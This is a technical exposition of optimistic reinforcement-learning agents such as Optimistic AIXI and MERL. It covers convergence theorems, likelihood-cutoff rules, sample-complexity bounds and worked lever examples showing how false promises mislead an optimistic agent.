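Optimistic AIXI starts with a finite set $\Xi$ of priors, each a complete mixture of hypotheses. After every step, the agent updates each prior on what it has seen and then follows the policy with the highest value under any prior in the set. The optimist with a list uses the same rule, but Optimistic AIXI never deletes anything. It is optimistic only in choosing between priors. Within each prior, every hypothesis counts in proportion to its weight, as it does for an ordinary Bayesian.

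This gives some protection against improbable hypotheses. Since no value exceeds 1, a false hypothesis with posterior weight $w$ can raise the value its prior promises by at most $w$. A hypothesis with a weight of one in a million in every prior can therefore change Optimistic AIXI's choice only if the values of the agent's options are within a millionth of each other.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest using the set to make the choice of programming language less arbitrary. Nobody has found one language that is the natural choice for defining the universal prior, so the designer could pick a few reasonable ones, such as C, Haskell or the lambda calculus, and give the agent the prior that each defines.

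A dogmatic prior then does no harm if the set also contains the ordinary prior $\xi$. Under $\nu$, the best policy is to follow $\pi$ forever, because leaving it only forfeits reward. The dogmatic prior therefore promises at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\,V_\xi^\pi(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\,V_\xi^*(h),$$

which is less than $V_\xi^*(h)$ whenever $\xi$ predicts that some policy is better than $\pi$. In that case the optimist ignores the threat and acts on $\xi$. It does not explore any more than $\xi$ alone would make it explore, though, and Orseau's result shows that this is sometimes too little.

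### Accepting both sides of a bet

As we saw in the first section, Sunehag and Hutter loosen the classical axioms about bets so that an optimist can count as rational. A bet is a list of payoffs, one for each possible outcome. The reverse of a bet has the same payoffs with the signs changed. A strictly rational agent satisfies four conditions:

1. It accepts or rejects every bet.
2. It accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the reverse.
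3. It accepts any positive multiple of an acceptable bet, and any sum of acceptable bets.
4. It accepts every bet that is certain to make a profit, and rejects none of them.

Only a Bayesian agent with a single prior satisfies all four.

The axioms for a rational optimist mostly concern rejection. The agent must either accept or reject each bet. It may accept both a bet and its reverse, but it must not reject both. It must also reject any multiple of a rejected bet, any sum of rejected bets, and any certain loss. These axioms allow the agent to have a set of distributions, which in Optimistic AIXI is the set of priors. Swapping acceptance and rejection gives the axioms for a pessimist, who accepts a bet only if every distribution in the set favours it.

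The standard Bayesian objection is that someone can exploit an agent that accepts both sides of a bet. Suppose one prior gives a probability of 0.1 that a lever works and another gives 0.9. The optimist will pay 0.8 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the lever works, because the second prior values the ticket at 0.9. It will also sell such a ticket for 0.2, because the first prior values it at 0.1. A trader who makes both deals gains 0.6 whether or not the lever works. The optimist would refuse the two deals as a package, because together they guarantee a loss, but it accepts each one separately.

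Sunehag and Hutter's reply, as in the first section, is that bets come one at a time and the agent learns from them. Once the agent has pulled the lever, both priors agree on whether it works, and at least one of the trader's two deals no longer looks attractive. This reply is convincing when the result arrives before the next offer, but if the result takes many steps to arrive, the trader has time to complete the second deal.

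A Bayesian can also object that its own calculations already include the value of information. In the two-lever example from the first section, the Bayes-optimal agent counted all the reward the trial could lead to later if the right lever gave reward. If it still refuses a trial, it expects less reward from trying than from refusing. Sunehag and Hutter partly accept this. They consider the strict axioms appropriate for an agent that can optimise a plan for its entire life, and intend the looser ones for agents that cannot.

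Their example is MC-AIXI-CTW, a practical approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.99999, it should look about 100,000 steps ahead, but its search stops at the end of the current game. An agent that will play a thousand games of Pac-Man but plans for only one has no reason to try a move whose benefits come in later games. Optimism can restore some of the exploration that a short planning horizon leaves out. This is a good reason for optimism in a program with limited computing power, but a weaker one for AIXI, which has no such limit. For AIXI, the case for optimism rests on the difficulty of choosing one prior and on what an optimistic agent can guarantee.

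The Bayesian agent has one guarantee of its own, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this guarantee is no reason to prefer the Bayesian agent to the optimistic one.

### Convergence by merging

Sunehag and Hutter first prove a convergence theorem for a single prior, which means for AIXI itself. The theorem has two conditions.

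The first is dominance. There must be a constant $c>0$ such that the prior $\xi$ gives every event at least $c$ times its true probability, written $\xi(\cdot) \ge c\,\mu(\cdot)$. A mixture that includes the true environment $\mu$ satisfies this automatically, with $c$ equal to the weight of $\mu$. A single deterministic model usually doesn't, because it gives probability zero to everything it rules out. The optimist with a list therefore has to delete models, while Optimistic AIXI can keep all its priors. (With noisy hypotheses that do not dominate the truth, Sunehag and Hutter drop those that gave the history too low a probability.)

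Dominance limits how often the prior can be badly wrong. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and $c = 0.01$. Then the probability that $\xi$ assigns to the agent's actual history can never fall below 0.01. Each time $\xi$ gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, this probability falls by at least half. That can happen at most six times, because a seventh would bring it down to $1/128$ or less, which is below 0.01. These surprises may come at any time, so we can't tell from this limit when the last one will come.

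For noisy environments, Blackwell and Dubins proved a similar result in 1962, which statisticians call merging of opinions. If $\xi$ dominates $\mu$, then with probability 1 their predictions of the whole future converge, in the sense that the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event goes to zero. This holds only along the path that the agent's own policy generates, and it is why a Bayesian agent learns the value of the policy it follows.

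The second condition is optimism. From some time on, the prior must promise at least as much as the best policy would really earn:

$$V_\xi^*(h_t) \ge V_\mu^*(h_t).$$

If both conditions hold, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which AIXI stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value. The proof is one line:

$$V_\mu^{\pi}(h_t) \;\ge\; V_\xi^{\pi}(h_t) - \varepsilon \;=\; V_\xi^*(h_t) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V_\mu^*(h_t) - \varepsilon .$$

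The first inequality comes from merging. The equality holds because AIXI follows the best policy for $\xi$, and the last step is the optimism condition. In the two-lever example, the last step fails when "rich" is true, because the Bayesian agent expects 0.5 but the right lever would earn 1.

Sunehag and Hutter admit that the optimism condition is restrictive. But the known alternative is to require a class of environments in which Bayesian agents always learn to act optimally. Only very particular classes qualify, such as Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

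With several priors, the optimism condition is easier to meet. Every prior in $\Xi$ must still dominate the truth, but at each late step only one has to predict enough reward, and it can be a different one each time. If the truth itself is one of the priors, the condition always holds.

The proof needs an extra argument because the agent may act on a different prior at every time step, and then no single prior describes its plan. Sunehag and Hutter define an environment $\hat\nu$ that takes its next prediction, at each history, from the prior the agent is using there. Whenever the agent changes priors, the new one promises at least as much as the old one, so the value of the agent's policy in $\hat\nu$ is at least the highest promise. Once all the priors have merged with the truth along the agent's path, $\hat\nu$ is also close to the truth there. The chain above then holds with $\hat\nu$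 in the middle.

The steps of the chain before the last one use only dominance. They show that the highest promise in the set eventually exceeds what the agent really earns by at most $\varepsilon$, so dominance alone is enough to stop large false promises from controlling the agent forever. The optimism condition is needed for the opposite error, where the priors underestimate something that the agent never tries, because merging cannot correct it.

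Merging does not depend on optimism either. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) adapts it to a pessimistic agent by tracking the environments that together hold more than a fixed share of the posterior weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states a version for environments that may end.

No finite set of universal priors can satisfy the optimism condition in every computable environment. If one did, the agent would be strongly asymptotically optimal in all of these environments, because each universal prior dominates them all. But Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can achieve this under a computable discount function, and Optimistic AIXI is deterministic once we fix a rule for ties. So for any such set, there is a computable environment in which the agent keeps underestimating the reward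 it could earn. In the abstract of their 2012 paper, Sunehag and Hutter accordingly write that optimism "alleviates" the problem of AIXI ending its exploration early.

### A journey along a line

A designer can also try to meet the optimism condition by adding a false hypothesis on purpose. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that starts at the left end of a line of six positions and can move one position left or right at each step. The first position gives a reward of 0, and the next four give −1. The last gives either +1 or −1, depending on which of two hypotheses is true. (Rewards below zero make no difference here, since we could shift and rescale them all to lie between 0 and 1.)

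If the agent walks to the right end and stays there, and the reward at that end is $r$, the value of its plan with $\gamma = 0.9$ is

$$-(1-0.9^4) + 0.9^4\,r \;\approx\; -0.344 + 0.656\,r .$$

Staying at the left end is worth 0, so the journey pays only if the expected reward at the other end exceeds about 0.52. Neither hypothesis is simpler than the other, so suppose that the agent gives them equal weight. The expected reward is then 0, and the agent stays where it is. It would also stay if we let it turn back after finding a reward of −1, because the journey would still be worth about −0.15. If the reward at the end is really +1, the agent misses a value of 0.31. (The article first assigns the reward of +1 to the environment $\nu_1$ and then says that the journey is optimal in $\nu_2$. The names seem to have changed places.)

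Now add a third hypothesis, with a weight of 0.2, under which the last position gives a reward of 3. The other two hypotheses have a weight of 0.4 each. The expected reward at the end becomes

$$0.4\times 1 + 0.4\times(-1) + 0.2\times 3 = 0.6,$$

so the agent sets out. The designer may be quite sure that the third hypothesis is false. Its only purpose is to get the agent to the last position, where a single observation refutes it.

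If the agent finds +1 there, exploring because of the false promise has gained it 0.31 in value. If it finds −1, it turns around and walks home, and the same exploration has lost it 0.61 in value, because it spent nine steps at a reward of −1 each.

Sunehag and Hutter claim that a high enough promise guarantees optimality for any discount factor. This is true of the agent's eventual behaviour, but the promise is useful only for a fairly narrow range of discount factors. When $\gamma$ is below about 0.84, the journey is not worth making even if the reward at the end is +1. When $\gamma$ is above about 0.93, and the agent can turn back, it makes the journey without the promise. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.2 would have to promise a reward of about 75 to make the agent go, and going would then lower its return under either of the original hypotheses.

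The method also needs a limit on reward well above what the true environment gives. If no reward can exceed +1, the designer can't add a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 3. The designer can instead give the agent a second prior in which the hypothesis with +1 at the end has a weight of 0.8. Under this prior, the expected reward for setting out is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, the same as before. Optimistic AIXI acts on this prior and sets out, although staying still has the higher expected reward under the first prior.

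### Rescue and capture

We can see in a smaller example why the same change can help or harm. An agent has a known action that pays 0.5 every time and an untried action that pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. One of its priors gives a probability of 0.1 that the untried action pays 1, and the other gives 0.9. Let $\gamma = 0.8$. If the trial fails, the agent goes back to the known action, so a prior with probability $p$ values the trial at

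$$p\times 1 + (1-p)\times 0.8\times 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.6\,p .$$

This is 0.46 under the first prior and 0.94 under the second. A Bayesian with only the first prior would keep to the known action, which is worth 0.5. Optimistic AIXI acts on the second prior and tries the other action. (At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first prior would value the trial at 0.505, so the agent wouldn't need the second one.)

If the action yields a reward of 1, the second prior has kept the agent from settling for half the attainable reward. If it yields 0, the same prior has misled the agent for one step, and the agent loses $0.2\times 0.5 = 0.1$. The agent makes the same calculation and the same choice in both cases, and it can't know which case it is in before it tries the action.

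A designer who puts the true chance of success at $q$ would expect to gain

$$0.5\,q - 0.1\,(1-q) = 0.6\,q - 0.1$$

by adding the second prior. This is positive when $q$ is above one sixth, and an ordinary Bayesian with the probability $q$ would make the trial under exactly the same condition. A designer who trusts this number therefore doesn't need the optimistic prior and could simply give the agent $q$. The optimistic prior is more useful to a designer who has no reliable number but knows that a failed trial costs little.

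A false threat can last longer than a false promise. To see this, let $\lambda$ be an environment that behaves like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 1 at every step once it leaves, where the dogmatic prior had a punishment. Suppose $\lambda$ has the weight that $\nu$ had, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then even a Bayes-optimal agent leaves $\pi$ as soon as it expects a reward below 0.9 from the next step of $\pi$. Under $\lambda$, waiting one step would lower its value, which is otherwise 1, by at least $0.1\times 0.1 = 0.01$, and the small weight left on $\xi$ can offset no more than 0.01. But the first reward below 1 after that refutes $\lambda$ and leaves the agent with $\xi$, whereas a threat with the same weight could have kept it on $\pi$ forever.

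A threat keeps Optimistic AIXI on $\pi$ only if all its priors make leaving look worse than staying, whereas it takes only one prior promising enough reward to draw it away. By contrast, one threatening prior can be enough to hold a pessimist that judges each policy by its lowest value under any prior. Adding a prior to the optimist's set can raise the highest promised value but never lower it. The addition can therefore free the optimist from a threat, but it can also introduce a false promise.

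## False promises in a noisy world

In a noisy environment, one disappointing result no longer refutes a hypothesis. If a hypothesis gives a lever a 99 per cent chance of producing a reward, a pull without a reward is unlikely but possible. Even a hundred such pulls in a row have a positive probability, $0.01^{100}$, so no run of results contradicts the hypothesis outright.

Merging solves this problem for Optimistic AIXI but not here, because a single noisy hypothesis usually doesn't dominate the truth. The hypothesis above still gives the lever a 99 per cent chance of producing a reward after any number of failures, so at some point the agent has to reject the hypothesis as too unlikely.

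### A cutoff on likelihood

Sunehag and Hutter base this decision on the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability that it gives to everything observed so far, given the agent's actions. Their agent starts with a finite class of $N$ hypotheses and a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1. At every step it follows the most promising hypothesis it still holds, observes the result, and drops each hypothesis $\nu$ for which

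$$\frac{\nu(h_t)}{\max_{\tilde\nu}\tilde\nu(h_t)} \le z .$$

With $z = 0.01$, a hypothesis has to go once some other hypothesis makes the history a hundred times more likely. (Comparing each likelihood with a weighted average of all of them gives nearly the same rule, and amounts to dropping hypotheses with a low posterior probability.)

The agent has to be a liberal optimist, meaning that it can drop a hypothesis even when the evidence hasn't counted against it. Suppose a hypothesis says a light is equally likely to turn green or red, and predicts a large reward if it turns green and none if it turns red. A red light is no evidence against this hypothesis, but the hypothesis now predicts no reward, so the agent should switch to another.

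Suppose two levers each give a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent knows that the first gives 1 with probability 0.5. The second gives 1 with probability 0.4, but under a false hypothesis, this probability is 0.99. The truth is the only other hypothesis, and the cutoff is $z = 0.01$. The optimist pulls the second lever because 0.99 is more than 0.5. Each reward of 1 multiplies the likelihood of the false hypothesis relative to the truth by $0.99/0.4 = 2.475$, and each reward of 0 multiplies it by $0.01/0.6$, or one sixtieth. If the first pull gives 0, the ratio is 0.017, which is still above the cutoff. If the second also gives 0, the ratio is below 0.0003 and the agent drops the false hypothesis.

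### The risk of dropping the truth

The same rule can remove the true hypothesis. If the second lever happens to pay on each of the first six pulls, which has a probability of $0.4^6 \approx 0.004$, the false hypothesis makes this history 230 times more likely than the truth does, and the agent drops the truth. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such accidents are rare. With probability at least

$$1 - z(N-1),$$

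the agent never drops the truth, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which its policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value.

The first half of the theorem rests on a fact about fair games. In the example, the likelihood ratio is multiplied by 2.475 with probability 0.4 and by one sixtieth with probability 0.6. The average factor is $0.99 + 0.01 = 1$, so the ratio neither rises nor falls on average. This is no coincidence. If the true probabilities of the possible outcomes $x$ are $\mu(x)$, the average factor is always

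$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)} = \sum_x \nu(x) = 1 .$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. We can think of it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games. Suppose he stops if he ever reaches 100. His expected wealth cannot exceed the 1 he started with, so his chance of reaching 100 is at most one in a hundred. Doob's martingale inequality states this for any target:

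$$P\left(\sup_t \frac{\nu(h_t)}{\mu(h_t)} \ge \frac{1}{z}\right) \le z .$$

The inequality covers the agent's whole life, so it holds however often the agent checks its hypotheses. It also holds for any policy, because the average factor is 1 whichever action the agent takes. The agent discards the true hypothesis only if one of the $N-1$ false hypotheses reaches the ratio $1/z$, and adding up their probabilities gives at most $z(N-1)$. For the two levers, this bound is 1 per cent, and the actual probability is about 0.45 per cent.

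The second half of the theorem uses a version of the previous section's merging result that doesn't require dominance. With probability 1, for each false hypothesis, either its likelihood relative to the truth goes to zero and the agent eventually drops it, or its predictions converge to the true ones along the agent's path. Since the class is finite, all the remaining hypotheses eventually predict nearly the same reward for the agent's own policy as the truth does. The proof then continues as for Optimistic AIXI, and the optimism condition holds because the truth is still in the class.

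The last sentence of the printed proof gives $z(N-1)$ as the probability that the truth stays in the class, but $z(N-1)$ is the bound on the probability that the truth is excluded. The slip is already in the 2012 version by Sunehag and Hutter. The theorem is correct in both versions.

A second discrepancy between the text and the printed algorithm matters only after the agent has removed the true hypothesis. The printed algorithm compares each hypothesis with the best one in the original class, while the text compares it with the best one still remaining. If the agent follows the text, six lucky pulls leave only the false hypothesis, and the agent pulls the worse lever forever. If it follows the printed algorithm, the removed true hypothesis still counts in the comparison, so the false one eventually falls below the cutoff too, and the agent has no hypothesis left to act on.

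The guarantee is meaningful only if the cutoff $z$ is smaller than $1/(N-1)$. A designer who accepts a probability $\delta$ of discarding the true hypothesis can set $z = \delta/(N-1)$. But a low cutoff makes every hypothesis harder to discard, including false ones that promise too much reward.

### Which false promise lasts longest

How long a false promise survives depends on how quickly its likelihood falls relative to the truth. Suppose that a lever pays with probability $p$ and a hypothesis puts this at $q$. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio changes by $\ln(q/p)$ when the lever pays and by $\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ when it doesn't. On average it falls with each pull by

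$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

the relative entropy between the two. To reach the cutoff, it has to fall by $\ln(1/z)$ in total, which takes about $\ln(1/z)/D(p\,\|\,q)$ pulls.

With $p = 0.4$ and $z = 0.01$, the agent loses an expected reward of 0.1 each time it pulls the second lever, since the first lever gives a reward with probability 0.5. Different false predictions then give the following estimates.

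| Predicted chance of reward | Relative entropy | Pulls before the agent drops it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.094 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.751 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.192 | 24 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 57 | 5.7 |
| 0.51 | 0.024 | 189 | 19 |

The estimates are slightly too low, because the last pull usually takes the ratio past the cutoff rather than exactly to it. This matters most for the prediction of 0.99. A single failure isn't quite enough to refute it, so the agent needs about 3.5 pulls on average and loses 0.35. For the prediction of 0.51, the estimate is too low by at most eight pulls.

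A modest overpromise therefore misleads the agent for much longer than an extravagant one and loses it much more reward. A hypothesis that predicts near-certain reward gives failure almost no probability, so a couple of failures are enough to refute it. A hypothesis that predicts reward with probability 0.51 gives failure a probability of 0.49, not far from the true 0.6, so each failure is only weak evidence against it. The optimistic agent follows either hypothesis just as readily, since both predict more than 0.5.

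There is a limit to how modest a promise can be and still attract the agent. A hypothesis that predicts anything below 0.5 has no effect on the optimist's choice. At just above 0.5, the promise lasts about 229 pulls and costs 23. To last longer, a false promise has to concern a better lever. If the second lever really pays with probability $0.5 - d$, where $d$ is small, the relative entropy at a prediction of 0.5 is about $2d^2$. The longest-lasting false promise then holds the agent for about

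$$\frac{\ln(1/z)}{2d^2}\ \text{pulls, at a total cost of about}\ \frac{\ln(1/z)}{2d}.$$

For a lever that pays with probability 0.49, this makes about 23,000 pulls and a loss of 230, although each pull costs only 0.01.

These totals don't discount later losses. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loses about 0.03 in value from the prediction of 0.99 and about 0.10 from the prediction of 0.51, counted from the first pull. The lower prediction is still worse, but by a factor of about three instead of more than fifty. The agent can never lose more than 0.01 in value by pulling the lever that gives a reward with probability 0.49, however long it keeps pulling.

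A smaller excess also took longer to expose in the deterministic case, but the time grew only logarithmically as the excess shrank. With noise, it grows with the inverse square of a small difference, because the agent has to work out whether low rewards come from a slightly worse lever or from bad luck.

A lower cutoff lengthens all these times in the same proportion. With a million false hypotheses and an accepted risk of 1 per cent, $z$ has to be $10^{-8}$, and the prediction of 0.51 lasts 757 pulls instead of 189. Keeping the true hypothesis among a million false ones therefore makes each false promise last only four times as long as with a single false one. The larger danger is that the agent may have to test many false hypotheses separately. The same pulls test every prediction about a lever, so ruling out both 0.99 and 0.51 takes few, if any, more pulls than ruling out 0.51 alone. But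 if ten different levers each have a hypothesis that wrongly predicts 0.51, the agent needs about 1,890 pulls at $z = 0.01$ and loses 189 in reward.

### Comparing predicted reward with actual reward

Lattimore and colleagues had already used another way to test noisy hypotheses in their agent MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning). Methods for Markov decision processes typically count how often one state follows another and drop models that don't fit the counts. In a general environment the same history never occurs twice, so MERL instead compares the reward it collects with the reward a hypothesis predicted.

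At each step, MERL looks for the two remaining hypotheses that disagree most about the value of some policy. If they differ by more than a quarter of the tolerance $\varepsilon$, it follows that policy for somewhat longer than an effective horizon. It then records how far the actual return fell short of the higher prediction and how far it exceeded the lower one. For the true hypothesis these records average zero, but for a false one they tend to add up. After $n$ tests, MERL drops a hypothesis if its total, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, has reached

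$$\sqrt{2n\log\frac{n}{\delta_1}},$$

where $\delta_1$ is a small fraction of the accepted error probability $\delta$. (MERL keeps separate totals for large and small disagreements, and checks them only at certain values of $n$.) When no two hypotheses disagree by more than $\varepsilon/4$, it follows the best policy of the first hypothesis on its list.

Sunehag and Hutter keep this test but have an optimistic agent choose the actions. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest prediction from any remaining hypothesis and compares that prediction with the lowest one for the same action. If the two predictions are far enough apart, the agent uses the reward to test both hypotheses.

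The smaller overestimate lasts longer under this rule too, because the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the overestimate. In the lever example, with two hypotheses and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it takes roughly 100 pulls to drop the prediction of 0.99 and 3,000 to drop the prediction of 0.51. The likelihood cutoff is much quicker because it uses the exact probabilities that each hypothesis assigns to the outcomes, whereas the return test uses only averages.

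The return test also uses only reward, so it leaves out evidence when a hypothesis that overpromises also predicts the wrong observations. A likelihood cutoff could reject the hypothesis on that evidence alone. But Sunehag and Hutter mention Hutter's counterargument that observations can be so complex that it may be better to select models by reward.

The counterargument is strongest when the class does not contain the true environment. Suppose the hypothesis that predicts 0.51 also predicts the images from the agent's camera slightly better than any rival does. Its log-likelihood falls behind by 0.024 per pull on rewards. If it gains 0.03 per pull on images, its overall likelihood keeps rising relative to its rivals, so the agent never drops it and loses 0.1 per pull forever. A return test would drop the hypothesis because its reward predictions are too high on average.

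### How many errors the agent makes

The theorem for the likelihood cutoff only concerns the limit and doesn't bound the number of errors. For MERL, Lattimore and colleagues prove such a bound, known as a sample-complexity bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps at which MERL falls short of the optimum by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)},$$

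apart from smaller logarithmic factors. This holds for any discount factor and any finite class that contains the truth. Values here run up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If we measure $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1 instead, the main factor becomes $N/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma))$. It then has a simple interpretation, since each of $N$ hypotheses may need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests, and each test lasts for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

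The lever example shows where the $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from. A hypothesis that overstates a lever's reward by $d$ can keep the optimist pulling that lever about $\ln(1/z)/(2d^2)$ times. These pulls count as errors only if $d$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, so the hypothesis can cause at most about $\ln(1/z)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ errors.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no agent can guarantee fewer errors than the order of

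$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The two bounds match except for logarithmic factors. They describe how the number of errors grows, but not how many errors to expect. With two hypotheses, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0$, the explicit constants in the proof allow more than six billion exploration phases.

For the optimistic version, Sunehag and Hutter can prove a bound only for $\gamma = 0$, where the agent considers only the next reward. The number of errors is then at most of the order $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log^2\frac{1}{\delta}$, again apart from logarithmic factors. The truth is very likely to remain in the class, and as long as it does, the highest promise is at least as high as the true optimum. If all remaining hypotheses agree to within $\varepsilon/2$ about the action with that promise, the action's true value is at most $\varepsilon/2$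 below the promise. The agent can therefore make an error only when the hypotheses disagree about its action. Each step with such a disagreement also tests the hypotheses, and the number of these tests is limited.

Sunehag and Hutter conjecture that the optimist also satisfies MERL's bound for discount factors between 0 and 1, but consider this even harder to prove than the bound for MERL. One likely difficulty is that MERL follows a single policy for a whole test, so it gets a clean sample of the return that the hypotheses disagreed about, but an optimist that reconsiders at every step may abandon the policy halfway. The restriction to $\gamma = 0$ is serious for false promises, because the agent then ignores rewards that come only after a long wait. The proof therefore doesn't cover levers that supposedly start to give reward at the 44th pull.

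### Later results

There seems to be no published proof of the conjecture for other discount factors. The closest result is by Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic MLE*. Their agent keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within $\beta$ of the best and follows the one that promises the most reward. This is the same cutoff with $z = e^{-\beta}$. They choose $\beta$ in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the model class's size to $\delta$, much like the choice $z = \delta/(N-1)$ above. *Optimistic MLE* does give a bound for a finite number of trials. In the problems it covers, the total shortfall of the optimistic policies over $K$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

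Two assumptions separate this from the conjecture. First, the agent's life consists of episodes of fixed length, each with a fresh start, so a mistake in one cannot spoil the next. Second, the structure of the class must limit the total error that models make about the new policies they recommend, even after predicting the results of all past policies well. This condition holds in many problems where a few hidden quantities govern everything the agent observes. It gives no useful limit when there are many unrelated levers, because predicting some well doesn't help predict the others. In some problems the agent must also try extra sequences of actions after the optimistic policy to learn enough, and the bound then doesn't cover the reward lost during those trials.

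*Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) adapts the method to quantum systems whose hidden state carries over from one step to the next.

*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves that in discounted problems with a finite number of fully visible states, where each action leads to at most two possible next states, an optimistic algorithm makes as few errors as any algorithm can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. This makes the conjecture more plausible, since discounting by itself doesn't prevent an optimistic algorithm from doing as well as possible, but the result doesn't cover general environments. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a classical result of the same kind for policies instead of environments. Without further assumptions, the number of samples needed in the worst case can grow with the number of policies under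 consideration.

### Exploring what is promising or what is uncertain

If MERL has the better proof, the case for the optimistic agent has to rest on how it explores. Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL looks for the largest disagreement, even when the outcome can't affect what the agent should do. In their example from the first section, an option worth at most 0.3 isn't worth testing when another is worth at least 0.7.

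Such tests can sacrifice considerable reward. Suppose that one lever yields 0.9 every time, and that a second yields 0.3 under the true hypothesis and nothing under a false one. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, with $\gamma = 0$, MERL runs roughly 400 exploration phases on the second lever before it drops the false hypothesis, and it loses at least 0.6 in reward in each phase. The optimist never pulls the second lever. It therefore keeps the false hypothesis forever, which is harmless because both hypotheses recommend the first lever.

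A pure explorer can thus be misled by a wider range of false hypotheses than an optimist can. A prediction that is too low can draw MERL to a poor lever as well as one that is too high, provided that another hypothesis disagrees with it. An optimist tests only predictions that exceed what it can get elsewhere. But both agents will test the false prediction of 0.51, however improbable it was at the start.

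Optimism can also be the more wasteful method when information is available separately from reward. Suppose that one of ten levers gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.4, and that a notice on the wall shows the number of the good one. Reading it takes one step and gives no reward. Each of the ten hypotheses names a different good lever, so an agent that assumes any one of them is true expects to learn nothing from the notice. The optimistic agent therefore skips it and tries the levers one after another. At $z = 0.01$, it may need about 57 pulls to rule out each of nine wrong levers, or some 510 in all, and lose about 100 in reward.

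An agent that explores to gain information would read the notice and lose at most 0.6. Lattimore's BayesExp agent, which Sunehag and Hutter also classify as irrational, can explore this way when its hypotheses disagree too much. The objection to pure exploration is therefore convincing when the only way to learn about an option is to try it, as with the levers that give rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, but not when an observation that sacrifices little reward can show which of several promises is true.

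## An endless supply of false promises

All the error bounds so far grow with the number of hypotheses. The optimist loses some time to each false promise, but a finite class eventually runs out of them. The class of all computable environments is infinite, and so are many much smaller classes. With an infinite class, a plain optimist can keep following false promises forever, even if it refutes each one within a few steps.

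### Seven presses at a time

An agent with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ has two buttons. Button $a$ gives a reward of 0.5 at every press, and button $b$ never gives any. The agent's class contains this true environment and a false hypothesis $D_k$ for every positive integer $k$. Under $D_k$, button $b$ gives no reward before its $7k$-th press and a reward of 1 at every press from then on. Presses of $b$ need not be consecutive to count.

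Under $D_1$, the first reward comes after six unrewarded presses of $b$. At the start, pressing $b$ is therefore worth $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$ under $D_1$, compared with 0.5 for $a$, so the optimistic agent presses $b$. The value under $D_1$ rises with each unrewarded press, through 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9 to 1. The seventh press gives no reward, which refutes $D_1$. But $D_2$ correctly predicted all seven results, and its first reward is now six unrewarded presses away. Pressing $b$ is worth 0.53 under $D_2$, so the agent keeps pressing it.

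This class always has a highest promised value, although an infinite class need not have one. When the agent switches to $D_2$, the rewards under $D_3$ and all later hypotheses are at least 13 unrewarded presses away. Waiting for them is worth at most $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$, so $a$ is the best action under these hypotheses for now. The same holds at every later stage.

The agent therefore presses $b$ forever and earns nothing. It follows any one hypothesis for at most seven steps, but the hypothesis it follows is always false. Its value is always 0.5 below the optimum, so the agent fails even the weak standard of optimality.

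The proof for finite lists fails at its first step, where the contradictions must end because each one shortens the list. With an infinite list, each contradiction also removes a hypothesis, but infinitely many remain, so there is no time $T$ after which the list stays the same. The true hypothesis still survives, the highest promise is never too low, and each overpromising hypothesis makes a wrong prediction soon after the agent starts to follow it.

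Dominance doesn't help either. Let each prior in an infinite set give $D_k$ a weight of 0.9 and the truth a weight of 0.1. When $D_k$ is six unpaid presses from its reward, this prior values seven presses of $b$, followed by a return to $a$ if they fail, at

$$0.9\times 0.9^6 + 0.1\times 0.9^7\times 0.5 \approx 0.502 .$$

That is just enough to attract Optimistic AIXI. Each of these priors gives every event at least a tenth of its true probability and matches the truth completely after press $7k$. But no step is late enough for all of them to match it, so the agent again presses $b$ forever.

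A Bayesian agent with a single prior over the whole class can't be kept pressing forever if that prior gives the truth any weight. Since the weights add up to 1, the total weight of $D_k$ and all later hypotheses approaches zero as $k$ grows. Eventually, the remaining promises are too improbable to justify another press. The optimist keeps pressing because it ignores these weights.

If the agent's hypotheses include all deterministic computable environments, then for every action, some hypothesis that fits the history predicts the maximum reward from then on. The plain optimistic rule therefore rates all actions equally, and the agent's choice depends only on how it breaks ties.

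### Infinitely many hypotheses, or infinitely many tests

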